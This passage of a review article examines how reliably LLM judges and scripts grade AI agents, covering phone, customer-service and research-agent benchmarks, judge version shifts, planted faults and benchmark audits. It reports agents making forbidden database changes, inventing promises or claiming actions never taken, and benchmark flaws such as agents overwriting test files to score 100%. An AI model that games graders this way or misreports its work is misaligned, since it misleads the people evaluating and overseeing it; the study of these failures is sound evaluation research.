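Precision did not predict how faithful a judge's ranking was, because it does not count the successes that a judge marks as failures. A judge can reach high precision by passing only the most obvious successes. The five judges with a precision above 90% did this, and all had a recall below 79%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working from AndroidArena's text log, had a precision of 91% but marked a third of the real successes as failures, and its ranking was the least faithful, at 0.69. Qwen with AgentRewardBench's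 method had a precision of only 80%, but it passed 95% of the successes and its ranking scored 0.96.

Balanced accuracy does better because it rises with J, the share of a true gap between two agents that remains in the judge's pass rates. When J is high, the gaps stay large compared with chance variation, so fewer agents with adjacent ranks switch order. F1 works in a similar way, since it is low whenever either precision or recall is low. Missed successes can change the order only if the judge misses a larger share for some agents than for others, which can happen when one agent tends to leave the relevant screen before stopping.

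These correlations are uncertain, with resampling of the tasks giving a range of about 0.65 to 0.92 for each of F1, accuracy and balanced accuracy, so the study does not show which of the three is best. All three have clearly higher correlations than precision, whose range is −0.23 to 0.30. The 24 entries were also unusually easy to rank because their success rates were far apart, partly due to differences in benchmark difficulty. On a leaderboard where the top five agents are within a few points of each other, the same judges would reproduce the ranking less accurately.

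For training, precision may still deserve the weight that Lù and colleagues gave it. The researchers trained a small phone agent once with each of two judges, which had the same accuracy, 88.8%, but precisions of 93.7% and 80.2%. At their best, the agent trained with the more precise judge solved 42.6% of the easy tasks and the other solved 39.9%. This is weak evidence, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

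### One judge model too strict, another too lenient

The researchers examined runs on which at least four of the five borrowed methods gave the wrong verdict. There were 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini, 30 of them false fails, and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of them false passes. Only 22 runs were in both sets.

GPT-5-mini's most common mistake was to rely on the last screen. In one run the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, and the judges failed it because the folder was no longer visible. Qwen mostly overlooked conditions in the request or accepted half-finished work. In one run the agent had to find the nearest parking lot and opened one from the search results, and the judges passed it without checking the distance. They also passed a run in which the agent typed a note correctly but never saved it.

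It would be wrong to conclude that GPT-5-mini is a strict judge and Qwen a lenient one. The published precision and recall figures make it possible to work out each judge's errors and overall pass rate on these runs, of which people passed 53%:

| Judge model | Method | Successes it failed | Failures it passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | A3, final state | 38% | 7% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | SPA-Bench | 5% | 15% | 57% |
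| Qwen2.5-VL | A3, final state | 17% | 20% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | SPA-Bench | 2% | 40% | 71% |

Both models were more lenient when they saw the whole run instead of the last screen, and GPT-5-mini's errors went from mostly too strict to mostly too lenient. Qwen was the more lenient model with either method. The table also shows that a judge can match the human pass rate and still make many errors. With A3's method, Qwen passed 53% of runs, the same as the human figure, but it misjudged almost one run in five. The rates matched because it wrongly passed about as many runs as it wrongly failed.

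A developer can also adjust how strict the grading is by changing the number of votes required for a pass. Pooling all six methods with GPT-5-mini and requiring three votes gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%.

### Forbidden changes to a database

Whether a phone agent found a parking lot is usually visible on the screen. A customer service run can look right throughout and still break a rule, which makes Im's study a harder test for graders. Im graded each of 2,160 conversations, covering 90 airline and retail tasks, in four ways. Two people then labelled 120 conversations for whether the agent had handled the task correctly, complied with the policy and made the right decision about whether to change the database. They read the policy and the full transcript and saw which changes the agent had made, but they did not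 see the reference solution or any grader's verdict.

The automated graders had very different information. The figures are for task success and are estimates for all 2,160 conversations, with errors as shares of all conversations:

| Grader | What it has | Agreement with people | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | The correct final database and required actions | 82% | 7% | 11% |
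| Minimal check | Whether the task calls for a change, and whether one took place | 77% | 22% | 2% |
| LLM judge | The customer's situation and a shortened transcript with tool calls | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| LLM judge with policy | The same, plus the company's policy | 62% | 38% | 0% |

The judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, agreed with the human labels 58% of the time, barely better than the 57% a script would have reached by passing every conversation. The judge passed 2,065 of the 2,160 conversations (96%), including 929 of the 1,007 that native scoring failed. Native scoring passed 53%. The judge's kappa with the human labels, calculated from the error rates above, is about 0.05, compared with 0.63 for native scoring.

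This leniency also makes the judge's 98.2% consistency less impressive, because two graders that each passed a random 95% of conversations would agree about 90% of the time.

The most serious errors were forbidden changes, in which an agent altered the database although the task called for no change and people judged the decision wrong. There were 11 among the labelled conversations. The GPT-4.1 mini judge passed all of them. Im then gave it the full transcripts, in case the shortening had removed the evidence, and it still passed 10. With the policy added it passed all 11 again. Two stronger models did better only in part:

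| Judge, with full transcripts | Forbidden changes it passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations it failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |

GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy has a perfect score in the first column because it failed almost every conversation, including 40 of the 55 in which the agent had done nothing wrong. A developer who tested this judge only on known violations would have missed those false rejections and approved it. Without the policy, Sol agreed with people on task success in 74% of conversations, which is well above the smaller judges but still significantly below native scoring.

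The minimal check caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a model, and Im recommends running it alongside a judge. This perfect result follows partly from the definition, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none, and the check fails every run of that kind. A fairer test is the full set of 53 conversations in which people judged the agent's decision about the database wrong. Native scoring failed 40 of these, the minimal check 24 and the GPT-4.1 mini judge between 6 and 9, depending on its input. In most of the conversations the minimal check missed, the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

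On policy compliance, the four graders agreed with the human labels between 60% and 67% of the time, less often than a script that calls every conversation compliant, which would agree 69% of the time. The two human labelers barely agreed with each other beyond chance on this question, so their labels can't be used to tell which grader judges compliance best.

### Why some studies report close agreement

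Other papers report judges that agree with people almost perfectly. In *SkillForgeBench*, Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with human judgments on 941 decisions about runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found 96% agreement, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other on 3.3% of decisions, about as often as either disagreed with the human judgments.

Part of the explanation is the question each judge had to answer. Im's judge gave one verdict on a whole conversation, while GPT-5.5 checked one criterion at a time. Two experts had already split compound criteria into single ones and given each an explicit condition for passing. GPT-5.5 also ran as an agent that could inspect the finished files, so it did not have to rely on the evaluated agent's account of them. It was also a much stronger model than GPT-4.1 mini, and the comparison can't separate the effect of model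 strength from that of the rubric.

Counting individual decisions also makes the agreement look closer. The 941 decisions come from 50 tasks with three scores each, or about six criteria per score. If 3.5% of decisions were disputed and the disputes fell at random, about one score in five would contain at least one disputed criterion. When a pass requires meeting every criterion, one disputed criterion can turn a pass into a fail. The totals still stayed close. When the agent had access to written instructions for the task, it met every criterion for the finished work on 54% of tasks according to the human judgments, and on 52% and 56% according to the two runs of the judge. On the process criteria, the figure was 26% in one run of the judge and 20% in the human judgments.

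The agreement is specific to this judge model, and the rubric alone does not guarantee it. When Li and colleagues gave the same runs and criteria to Claude Sonnet 5.5, the 52% fell to 30%, which is 24 points below the human figure. They emphasise that the three agents they tested stayed in the same order, which is reassuring for a ranking, but the estimate of how often Claude Opus 4.8 finishes the job differs greatly between the two judges.

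*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports good but lower agreement. This Apple benchmark tests agents that must act on images, for example by reading an event poster and adding the event to a calendar. Three experts independently labelled the same 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.78 among them. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the experts' majority label on 86 runs, for a kappa of 0.71. The experts passed 44 runs and the judge passed 34. Only two of the judge's passes were false, so it must have failed 12 of the 44 runs that the experts passed.

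The judge is probably this strict because a run has to pass all five of its checks, which include whether the agent completed the task and whether it caused side effects. If the judge wrongly failed each check 6% of the time, independently, it would fail 27% of the successful runs, which matches the observed share. The choice of model also contributed. Ma and colleagues picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 over two other candidates partly because it made the fewest false passes.

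Ma and colleagues advise readers to treat the published success rates as a lower bound, but the understatement differs between agents. If the error rates from the 100 runs held for all agents, the Rogan-Gladen formula would raise the best agent's score from 49% to about 65% and leave the weakest agent's at 12%. The judge's errors may therefore be why even the best model appears to complete fewer than half of the tasks. The 65% estimate is uncertain by many percentage points because there are only 44 labelled successes.

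### Good order, wrong level

A judge can rank responses well and still give every one the wrong score. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) studied this on single pieces of AI-written text rather than on agents' runs. American workers provided 4,501 ratings of responses to tasks from occupations in which they had experience, using a scale from 1 to 9 on which 7 means the response is just good enough to use without editing. Thirty-three judge configurations from six model families rated the same responses.

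If a worker grades five drafts 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and an automated judge grades the same drafts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the judge would get a perfect score on any test based on ranking, because the order is identical. But if a draft needs at least a 7 to be used as it is, three drafts qualify under the worker's grades and none under the judge's.

The real judges differed almost as much, accepting between 3.0% and 97.9% of the responses, while workers accepted 61.1%. Claude Opus 4.7, which accepted the fewest, scored responses 3.2 points lower than the workers on average. When two responses to the same task had different worker ratings, all 33 judges picked the one workers had rated higher more often than chance, with a median of 63%. A judge's accuracy on these pairs was of little use in predicting its average score. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned judge both ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly,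 yet their average scores were 4.4 points apart.

A grader can have an average score close to the human average and still get the pass rate wrong. GPT-OSS-120B scored responses only 0.12 points higher than the workers on average, but it accepted 78.4% of them because its scores were bunched close to the pass mark.

Lyu and Thompson also tested the effect of selecting a judge by its ranking ability. They repeatedly chose a judge on half of the tasks and checked it on the other half. Judges selected by ranking ability had an average error of 10.5 points in the share of acceptable responses. Selecting for accuracy on that share instead reduced the error to 5.8 points, with very little loss of ranking ability.

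The best LLM judge ordered 66% of the pairs correctly, only slightly better than the 64% achieved by a simple statistical model that weighs only the words in a response and was trained on the workers' other ratings. The workers' ratings are also noisy, with only one for each response, so no judge could have matched them perfectly. But random disagreement among workers would not explain why 29 of the 33 judges scored too low on average.

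Judges of phone agents can also rank entries well while misstating their success rates. Qwen, using SPA-Bench's method, ranked the 24 entries well, at 0.92, but misstated their success rates by 17 points on average, the largest error of all 30 judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using A3's final-state method, ranked them slightly worse, at 0.87, but was off by only 11 points.

### Rule-based graders under the same test

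Scripts also need to be compared with human labels, since a reference solution or a test can be wrong. MobileJudgeBench includes 205 runs from AndroidWorld, a benchmark with its own scripts for checking the state of the phone. The scripts agreed with the human labels on 94.6% of these runs, more than any of the LLM judges tested there as training signals. The published rates imply that the scripts failed about 10 of 78 successful runs and passed only one failed run, which would lower the success rate from 38% to 34%. Lù and colleagues found similar under-reporting of success for web agents, and native scoring in Im's study also made more false fails than false passes.

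METR's comparison had the opposite result, with maintainers willing to merge far fewer AI-written changes than passed the tests. The results differ partly because AndroidWorld's scripts and the graduate students both checked whether the agent had done what the user asked, while maintainers also care about style and the project's conventions, which tests don't cover.

The design of METR's study also contributes to the gap. METR counted every change that failed the tests as rejected, so it could find false passes but not false fails. If maintainers would have merged some of the failed changes, the true gap would be smaller. A complete comparison needs human verdicts on both the runs the grader passed and the runs it failed.

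### How much weight the labels can bear

Each of these studies treats the human label as the truth, although people disagree about a substantial share of runs. In MobileJudgeBench, two annotators agreed on 88.4% of labels, which would mean that each was wrong about 6% of the time if they made mistakes independently and at the same rate. Discussion presumably removed many of those mistakes from the final labels, but some of the best judge's 9% error may still be errors in the labels. That judge's 90.9% doesn't show that it is better than a human, because it measures agreement with labels that people had already discussed, while the 88.4% measures agreement between two people before discussion.

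It is also unclear how independent Im's labels are. One of the two raters was Im, and the other was a colleague from the same company who had no part in designing the study. They disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations and settled their disagreements together. Im repeated the analysis using only the labels on which both had initially agreed. The main results held, except on policy compliance, where the ranking of the graders changed.

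The most striking results come from small samples. For a judge that passes 10 of 11 forbidden changes, the 95% interval for its true pass rate runs from 59% to nearly 100%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed 6 of 11, it runs from 23% to 83%. The data are enough to show that these judges can't be trusted to stop forbidden changes, but not to estimate how many they would pass at a real airline. The 96% agreement on *SkillForgeBench* comes from many more decisions, but all of them involve one agent on 50 tasks.

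A judge that does well on one benchmark may also not do well on another. MobileJudgeBench tested this by choosing the judge, out of 30, that was most accurate on five of its source benchmarks and trying it on the sixth. The chosen judge ranked between first and ninth, on average 2.2 points behind the best. That is encouraging, but all six benchmarks involve Android phones and the same four agents. MobileJudgeBench also tested WebJudge-7B, a model trained to judge web agents, and its accuracy was 76.3%, below all 30 of the other judges.

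The agents in these studies are far behind the models that companies now deploy. Im's conversations came from GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, and the strongest agent in MobileJudgeBench was GPT-5-mini. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that judges of web agents were more lenient towards stronger agents. If this is also true for phone and customer-service agents, the false-pass rates from these studies are too low for current agents, and measuring the difference would require new labels on those agents' own runs.

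## Experiments that change the judge and hold the agent's run fixed

Comparisons with human labels show how often a judge is wrong, but they rarely show why. Some researchers therefore keep the agent's run the same and change one thing about the judge, such as its model, its prompt or the material it is given, so that the agent can't be the reason for a change in the score. Others make a known change to the run, such as removing a required check, and see whether the judge detects it.

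### One conversation, graded 100 times

Microsoft ran an experiment of this kind on the LLM judges in Foundry, its platform for building agents. *Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reports that the researchers generated 600 conversations, with 3,378 turns in total, in which an agent used ten map functions to answer questions about places, distances and weather. The agent always ran on GPT-4o-mini, but its instructions made it excellent, average or bad. Half of the simulated users asked clear questions and half asked vague ones.

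Four evaluators then graded whether the agent had understood and met the user's intent, called its tools correctly, followed its instructions and given a relevant answer. The researchers ran these evaluators with five OpenAI models as judges, at temperature 0, and compared the grades with those of seven human experts who used the same rubrics.

To test repeatability, they graded one input 100 times with the intent evaluator on each model. The last two columns convert the grades into pass rates:

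| Judge model | Graded 3 | Graded 4 | Graded 5 | Pass rate, pass mark 3 | Pass rate, pass mark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 | 34 | 62 | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48 | 52 | 0 | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 69 | 17 | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 90 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

With a pass mark of 3, which appears in Microsoft's sample output, every judge passes this input every time. With a pass mark of 4, the pass rate ranges from 52% to 100% depending on the judge model. A developer who used GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and regraded the input after a failure would have about an even chance of a pass without changing the agent.

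The likely cause, according to kaiqi, is that the model assigns two scores almost equal probability, so tiny differences in hardware or sampling decide between them. This input was probably noisier than most, since the scores in the table have an average variance of about 0.24, compared with 0.09 or less for the intent evaluator in the wider study. Im's judge, which also ran on GPT-4.1 mini, almost always gave the same verdict when rerun. Variation between the judge's repeat runs therefore matters most for agent runs that score close to the pass mark.

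Changing the judge model had a broader effect. With the first version of the intent evaluator, two models gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 75.6% of the time and the same score out of 5 58.7% of the time. The human experts agreed with each other on 89% to 93% of verdicts and 60% to 70% of scores. On relevance and tool calls, the leading models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Intent was harder to judge, partly because the models struggled to decide when to give partial credit.

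Microsoft compared this evaluator with a revised version:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict from two judge models | 75.6% | 88.9% |
| Same verdict as people | 66.0% | 75.7% |
| Precision | 61.6% | 90.5% |
| Recall | 83.3% | 62.2% |

The revision removed most false passes but added false fails. If precision and recall refer to passes, these figures imply that people passed about half of the sample, while the first version passed about two thirds and the second just over a third. An agent's pass rate could therefore fall by about 30 points after the update even if the agent had not changed, so the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. Developers still have good reason to adopt the second version, because its J is about 0.55, up from 0.3, which means it preserves more of a true gap between agents.

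Microsoft's evaluators with more consistent scores also agreed better with people. The post concludes that a small set of human labels is enough when a judge is consistent and its prompt is clear. That seems too optimistic, since the most consistent judge can still be biased, as Norman and colleagues found.

### When a new judge preserves the ranking

Microsoft's five judges came from one company. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, compared judges from two. Their test, Proactivity-Gym, simulates a week or more of a user's life, in which an agent should offer useful help without waiting for a request. They ran 23 combinations of model and scaffold 90 times each, then gave all 2,070 trajectories to Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash with the same prompts and the agents' identities hidden:

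| What the judge graded | Qwen | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Work is correct and supported by evidence (0 to 1) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Work is complete and usable (0 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Agent gave the urgent task priority | 31% | 57% |
| Agent also explicitly put off the competing task | 12.5% | 7.9% |
| User's likely trust in the agent (1 to 5) | 3.34 | 3.20 |

Gemini gave higher scores for the quality of the work but lower scores on the last two measures. With scores averaged over each combination's runs, the two judges ranked the 23 combinations almost identically on overall task capability, with a rank correlation of 0.999. The correlation on the other measures was between 0.95 and 0.97.

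The scores moved while the ranking held because nearly all the differences between the judges went in the same direction. On correctness, the average absolute difference between the judges equals the average difference, which is possible only if Gemini scored practically every run at least as high as Qwen did. This is harmless on a leaderboard where one judge grades every agent, but it matters a great deal to a company that releases an agent only if it scores at least 0.5 on correctness. An average agent in this test would fail with Qwen and pass with Gemini, so the company has to set its threshold for a particular judge and check it again whenever the judge changes.

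Two features of the experiment also helped produce the correlation of 0.999. Up to three of the five parts of the capability score come from rules, which give the same result whichever model judges the rest. The combinations' capability scores also varied widely, from 14 to 67 out of 100. But on single runs, the judges disagreed 27% of the time about whether the agent had prioritized the urgent task.

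*AgentVidBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about videos, reports a similar result with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. On the same 600 trajectories, any two judges' scores differed by 0.10 to 0.11 on average and correlated at 0.83 to 0.86. The paper calls the score stable, which is fair for comparing averages, but a difference of 0.10 can still change whether an individual run passes.

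Updating a judge to a newer version of the same model can change rankings more than either of these swaps. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation, and 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the top group changed from version 3.1. These changes are larger than those in Proactivity-Gym partly because each proposal is ranked on its own, while an agent's rank in Proactivity-Gym is based on an average over 90 runs.

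The new Mistral judge gave nearly all the proposals the same score, but it still listed flaws and wrote reasons specific to each one, so reading its explanations would not have revealed the problem. A reworded prompt restored some of the variation, and the same model could still distinguish good work from bad on code reviews. Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 gradings before any update to the judge. If scores have only shifted, developers can recalibrate them. If the order has changed, they need to rescore the old items, and if almost everything gets the same score, they shouldn't use the new judge.

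### Other opinions in the prompt

A judge can also change its score when it reads more than the work it is grading. This matters when several agents discuss a task, because the developer must decide whether the judge reads the discussion or only the result. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the same written answer twice, once alone and once next to the views of six invented, named people. These people either all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly.

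On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the six were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings barely changed. Adding the discussion to the prompt could therefore raise or lower the scores of the same answers, depending on the judge.

The judges agreed poorly even without the extra opinions. Krippendorff's alpha among the four open models was only 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experiment used short answers to exam-style questions instead of tool-using runs, so real agents' discussions may have different effects.

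In tests with phone agents, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* found that changing the screenshot resolution or adding the agent's own reasoning to the judge's input had little effect on the judge's accuracy.

### Reading the score from token probabilities

The number that a judge prints is usually the most probable of several. Suppose a judge gives a run a 55% chance of deserving a 4 and a 45% chance of a 3. It prints 4. If a trivial change reverses the two percentages, it prints 3, and the score drops by a full point. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can use the expected score instead:

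$$E = \sum_k k\,p_k$$

Here p_k is the probability of score k. In this example, the expected score E falls only from 3.55 to 3.45. Expected scores would make many of the borderline results in Microsoft's table more stable, but they need their own pass mark, because 3.55 and 3.45 both fall below 4.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested the two methods on human-scored summaries, dialogue, translations and other texts. In most combinations of dataset and judge model, the expected score matched human rankings of the texts more closely. Each of the five scales tested, from 1–3 to 1–100, came first in at least one of 30 combinations. Computing the expected score requires access to the judge model's probabilities, so it can't be used with every judge.

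### Faults planted in a correct run

Changing the judge shows that scores depend on it, but not which score is right. Planting faults in a run provides a known answer without human labels. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a script handled 100 customer-support requests correctly, and a program made 300 faulty versions, each by changing one step and replaying the run. The program planted 50 faults of each of six types, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible.

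Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. For these types, a judge that read only the request and the reply received exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the clean run it came from. The judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, and flagged the matching clean runs equally often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the matching clean runs from the flag rate on the faulty ones, which gives zero here.

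In a later rerun with the same model and prompt but newer inference software, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the same faults. It also flagged 23 of the 100 clean runs, down from 33. The difference in flag rate between faulty and clean runs remained zero, so the lower detection rate did not reflect a change in the judge's ability to detect faults.

When the prompt included every step and told the model to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Both the visible steps and the instruction contributed to this result. When the prompt showed every step but asked only about the reply, the difference in flag rates between faulty and clean runs fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The model still flagged every refund that the agent issued without a check or for the wrong amount, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 cases in which the agent used the wrong tool.

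Even the step-by-step judge was poor at checking the agent's reply. One type of fault added an invented promise, in one of four wordings, to an otherwise correct run. The judge caught the voucher offer in all 8 runs but caught the other three promises in only 1 of 42. In one case, the agent said it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record, and the judge went through all six steps and approved the run.

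Faults are harder to find in the long trajectories of research agents. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to plant 472 faults in these agents' reasoning, tool use and final reports, and two annotators checked each one. Fourteen judge models scored the original and altered versions separately. A judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

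The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning faults, 54.5% of tool-use faults and 47.5% of faults in reports. These results are poor, but rates near 50% are not equivalent to guessing here, because a tie counts as a failure. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning faults, probably because it usually gave both versions the same score.

Judges often missed faults they could find only by checking a claim or step against the evidence. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.4 caught 10 of 11 faults in the structure of tool use but only 20 of 54 faults where the evidence did not support the step.

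The Judge Reliability Harness, a tool from the research organisation RAND, edits transcripts in both directions. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, used it on AgentHarm, a test of how agents respond to harmful requests. They made 16 transcripts that broke the rubric and 16 that satisfied it:

| Judge model | Violations it missed (of 16) | Correct transcripts it failed (of 16) |
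|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |

The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.5, missed the most violations, although a difference of three transcripts could be due to chance. Making the test also took a lot of manual work, because reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations after the language model had edited them.

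Dev and colleagues also conclude that judges handle changes to spacing and indentation worse than paraphrases, but their data support this only weakly. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected score 35% to 53% of the time after layout changes and 37.5% on exact copies, so the layout can't explain the errors. On two safety benchmarks, layout changes lowered accuracy by 1 to 18 points compared with exact copies, but each test used only about ten texts.

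*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine alterations to agents' runs, including a swapped tool, a missing argument, a changed tool result and redundant extra steps. The extra steps test whether a judge prefers longer runs. The results published so far cover only text answers, judged by one small model in four languages. In Swahili, that model chose the same answer in both presentation orders for only 48% of pairs.

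### From planted faults to real ones

A faulty run and its clean version differ only in the fault, so a difference in the verdicts must come from the fault or from chance variation in the judge. The design can't show how many faults the judge would miss in real use, because the researcher decides which faults to plant and how often.

Mohammadi checked this by having the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model handle 60 support requests itself. A rule-based checker found problems in 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-by-step judge caught only 6 of these, though it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the other seven, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a solution. None of the planted faults followed this pattern.

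The planted runs were also short, at about six steps. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* cites an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, because long runs differ from short ones in other ways. Still, error rates measured on six-step runs are a poor guide to how well a judge performs on much longer ones.

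### Do judges favour their own outputs?

Errors that affect some agents more than others can change a ranking. One possible source is self-preference, a judge model's tendency to score its own outputs higher than they deserve. Family preference is the same tendency toward related models, usually from the same company.

Raw comparisons seem to show self-preference in some models and the reverse in others. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own outputs an average of 1.09 points higher than other models' outputs, GPT-5.5 0.86 higher and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 higher. Grok 4.3 scored its own outputs 0.67 points lower and Qwen3.6-35B 0.90 lower. The other five judges showed no statistically clear difference.

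These gaps could reflect favouritism or merit, since a fair judge would also give GPT-5.5's answers higher scores if they were better than its competitors'. When the researchers controlled for confounding factors, the apparent self-preference disappeared. They also found that labels naming the judge or another model as the author could bias the judge's scores in both directions.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) identifies another confounding factor. A model that gets a hard question wrong will often fail to recognise a wrong answer to that question when it judges, whoever wrote the answer. The paper proposes measuring self-preference as how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a better one, minus how often it prefers a wrong answer from a different model of similar ability.

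By contrast, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that adjusted for response quality and still found that judges favoured models from their own family. Pombal and colleagues found this preference even when judges used a rubric. One possible explanation is that a judge may prefer text it would have been likely to write itself.

The sceptics have shown that a raw gap is not evidence of bias, but they have not shown that every judge is neutral. Most of this research is about single responses, so the size of the effect on agents' runs is still unclear. A benchmark could test for this bias by having judges from several companies grade the same runs and checking whether each company's agents do better under its own judge than under the others.

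### Panels, rubrics and reference answers

Using several judges is a common remedy for the weaknesses of one. Averaging helps to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If m judges have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Liu and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.78 among six small judge models. At that correlation, averaging all six reduces the typical error by about 10%, compared with 59% if the errors were independent. Even an unlimited number of such judges would reduce it by only 12%.

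Pooling the six judges with equal weights gave an average rank correlation of 0.304 with human scores, lower than the 0.341 of the best single judge for each test. A pool with weights learned from human-scored examples reached 0.383. Its lead over the best single judge could have been due to chance in the first ten tests and became statistically clear, at 0.039, only after six more tests were added.

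Combining several gradings has brought no measurable gain in tests on agents' runs either. On the edited AgentHarm transcripts, the best panel of three judges was exactly as accurate as the best single judge. Mohammadi had one model grade each run three times and took the majority vote, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three gradings had flagged the run.

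A panel of judges can't remove a bias that all its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example from ratings of how wordy a response is. The LLM judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the response's length, compared with 0.44 for ratings by people, who apparently took more than length into account.

The two judges in Proactivity-Gym, Qwen and Gemini, may also share a bias. They gave Claude Opus 5 high ratings for trust, although it took the degree of initiative that the user wanted in only 52% of tasks. In a separate study by Oh and colleagues, 30 people read logs in which an agent first respected a user's preference about initiative and then ignored it. Their trust dropped by 1.86 points on a five-point scale, even though the agent's work was correct. The close agreement between the two judges did not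 reveal this difference between their ratings and people's reactions.

Smaller judging tasks and clearer rubrics have generally improved judges' accuracy more than panels have. When Wang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 a single step instead of the whole trajectory, its success rate on reasoning faults rose from 37% to 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24% to 55%. Some faults, such as drifting off the topic, were easier to notice in the full text. Adding a rubric improved every tested judge's results on final reports, by up to 34 points, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate on single reasoning steps from 34% to 21%. Scoring several criteria at once may be too demanding for a weaker model.

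Reference answers also helped judges separate correct answers from wrong ones. The four open judges in Guerra and colleagues' experiment gave known correct answers an average of 3.91 points out of 5 and known wrong answers 2.32. When the prompt included the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, which roughly doubled the gap. An airline can write reference answers for a small set of test requests and use them to check its judge.

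## Audits of published benchmarks and leaderboards

An audit checks a score that is already public, whereas planting faults or swapping judges tests a grader under conditions that the researcher controls. The auditor is an outsider who reads the tasks and grading code or recomputes the score from saved runs. Audits of agent benchmarks have found some scores that were far too high and others that were far too low. They have also traced a 13-point gap between two scaffolds mainly to the grader not having run.

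### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) reviews 17 widely used benchmarks and presents a checklist based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. A task fails this condition if, for example, the agent can read the answer in a file left on the test machine. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent solved the task, so tests that pass a buggy program violate it.

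The researchers applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. They then ran experiments to measure how much some of the flaws mattered:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible requests | Up to 38 points too high |
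| KernelBench (code for graphics cards) | Test inputs vary in their values but not in shape or memory layout | 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader accepts answers padded with irrelevant text, and some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| OSWorld (operating a computer), Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
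| CVE-Bench (attacking web applications) | A command in a log counts as a successful attack even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |

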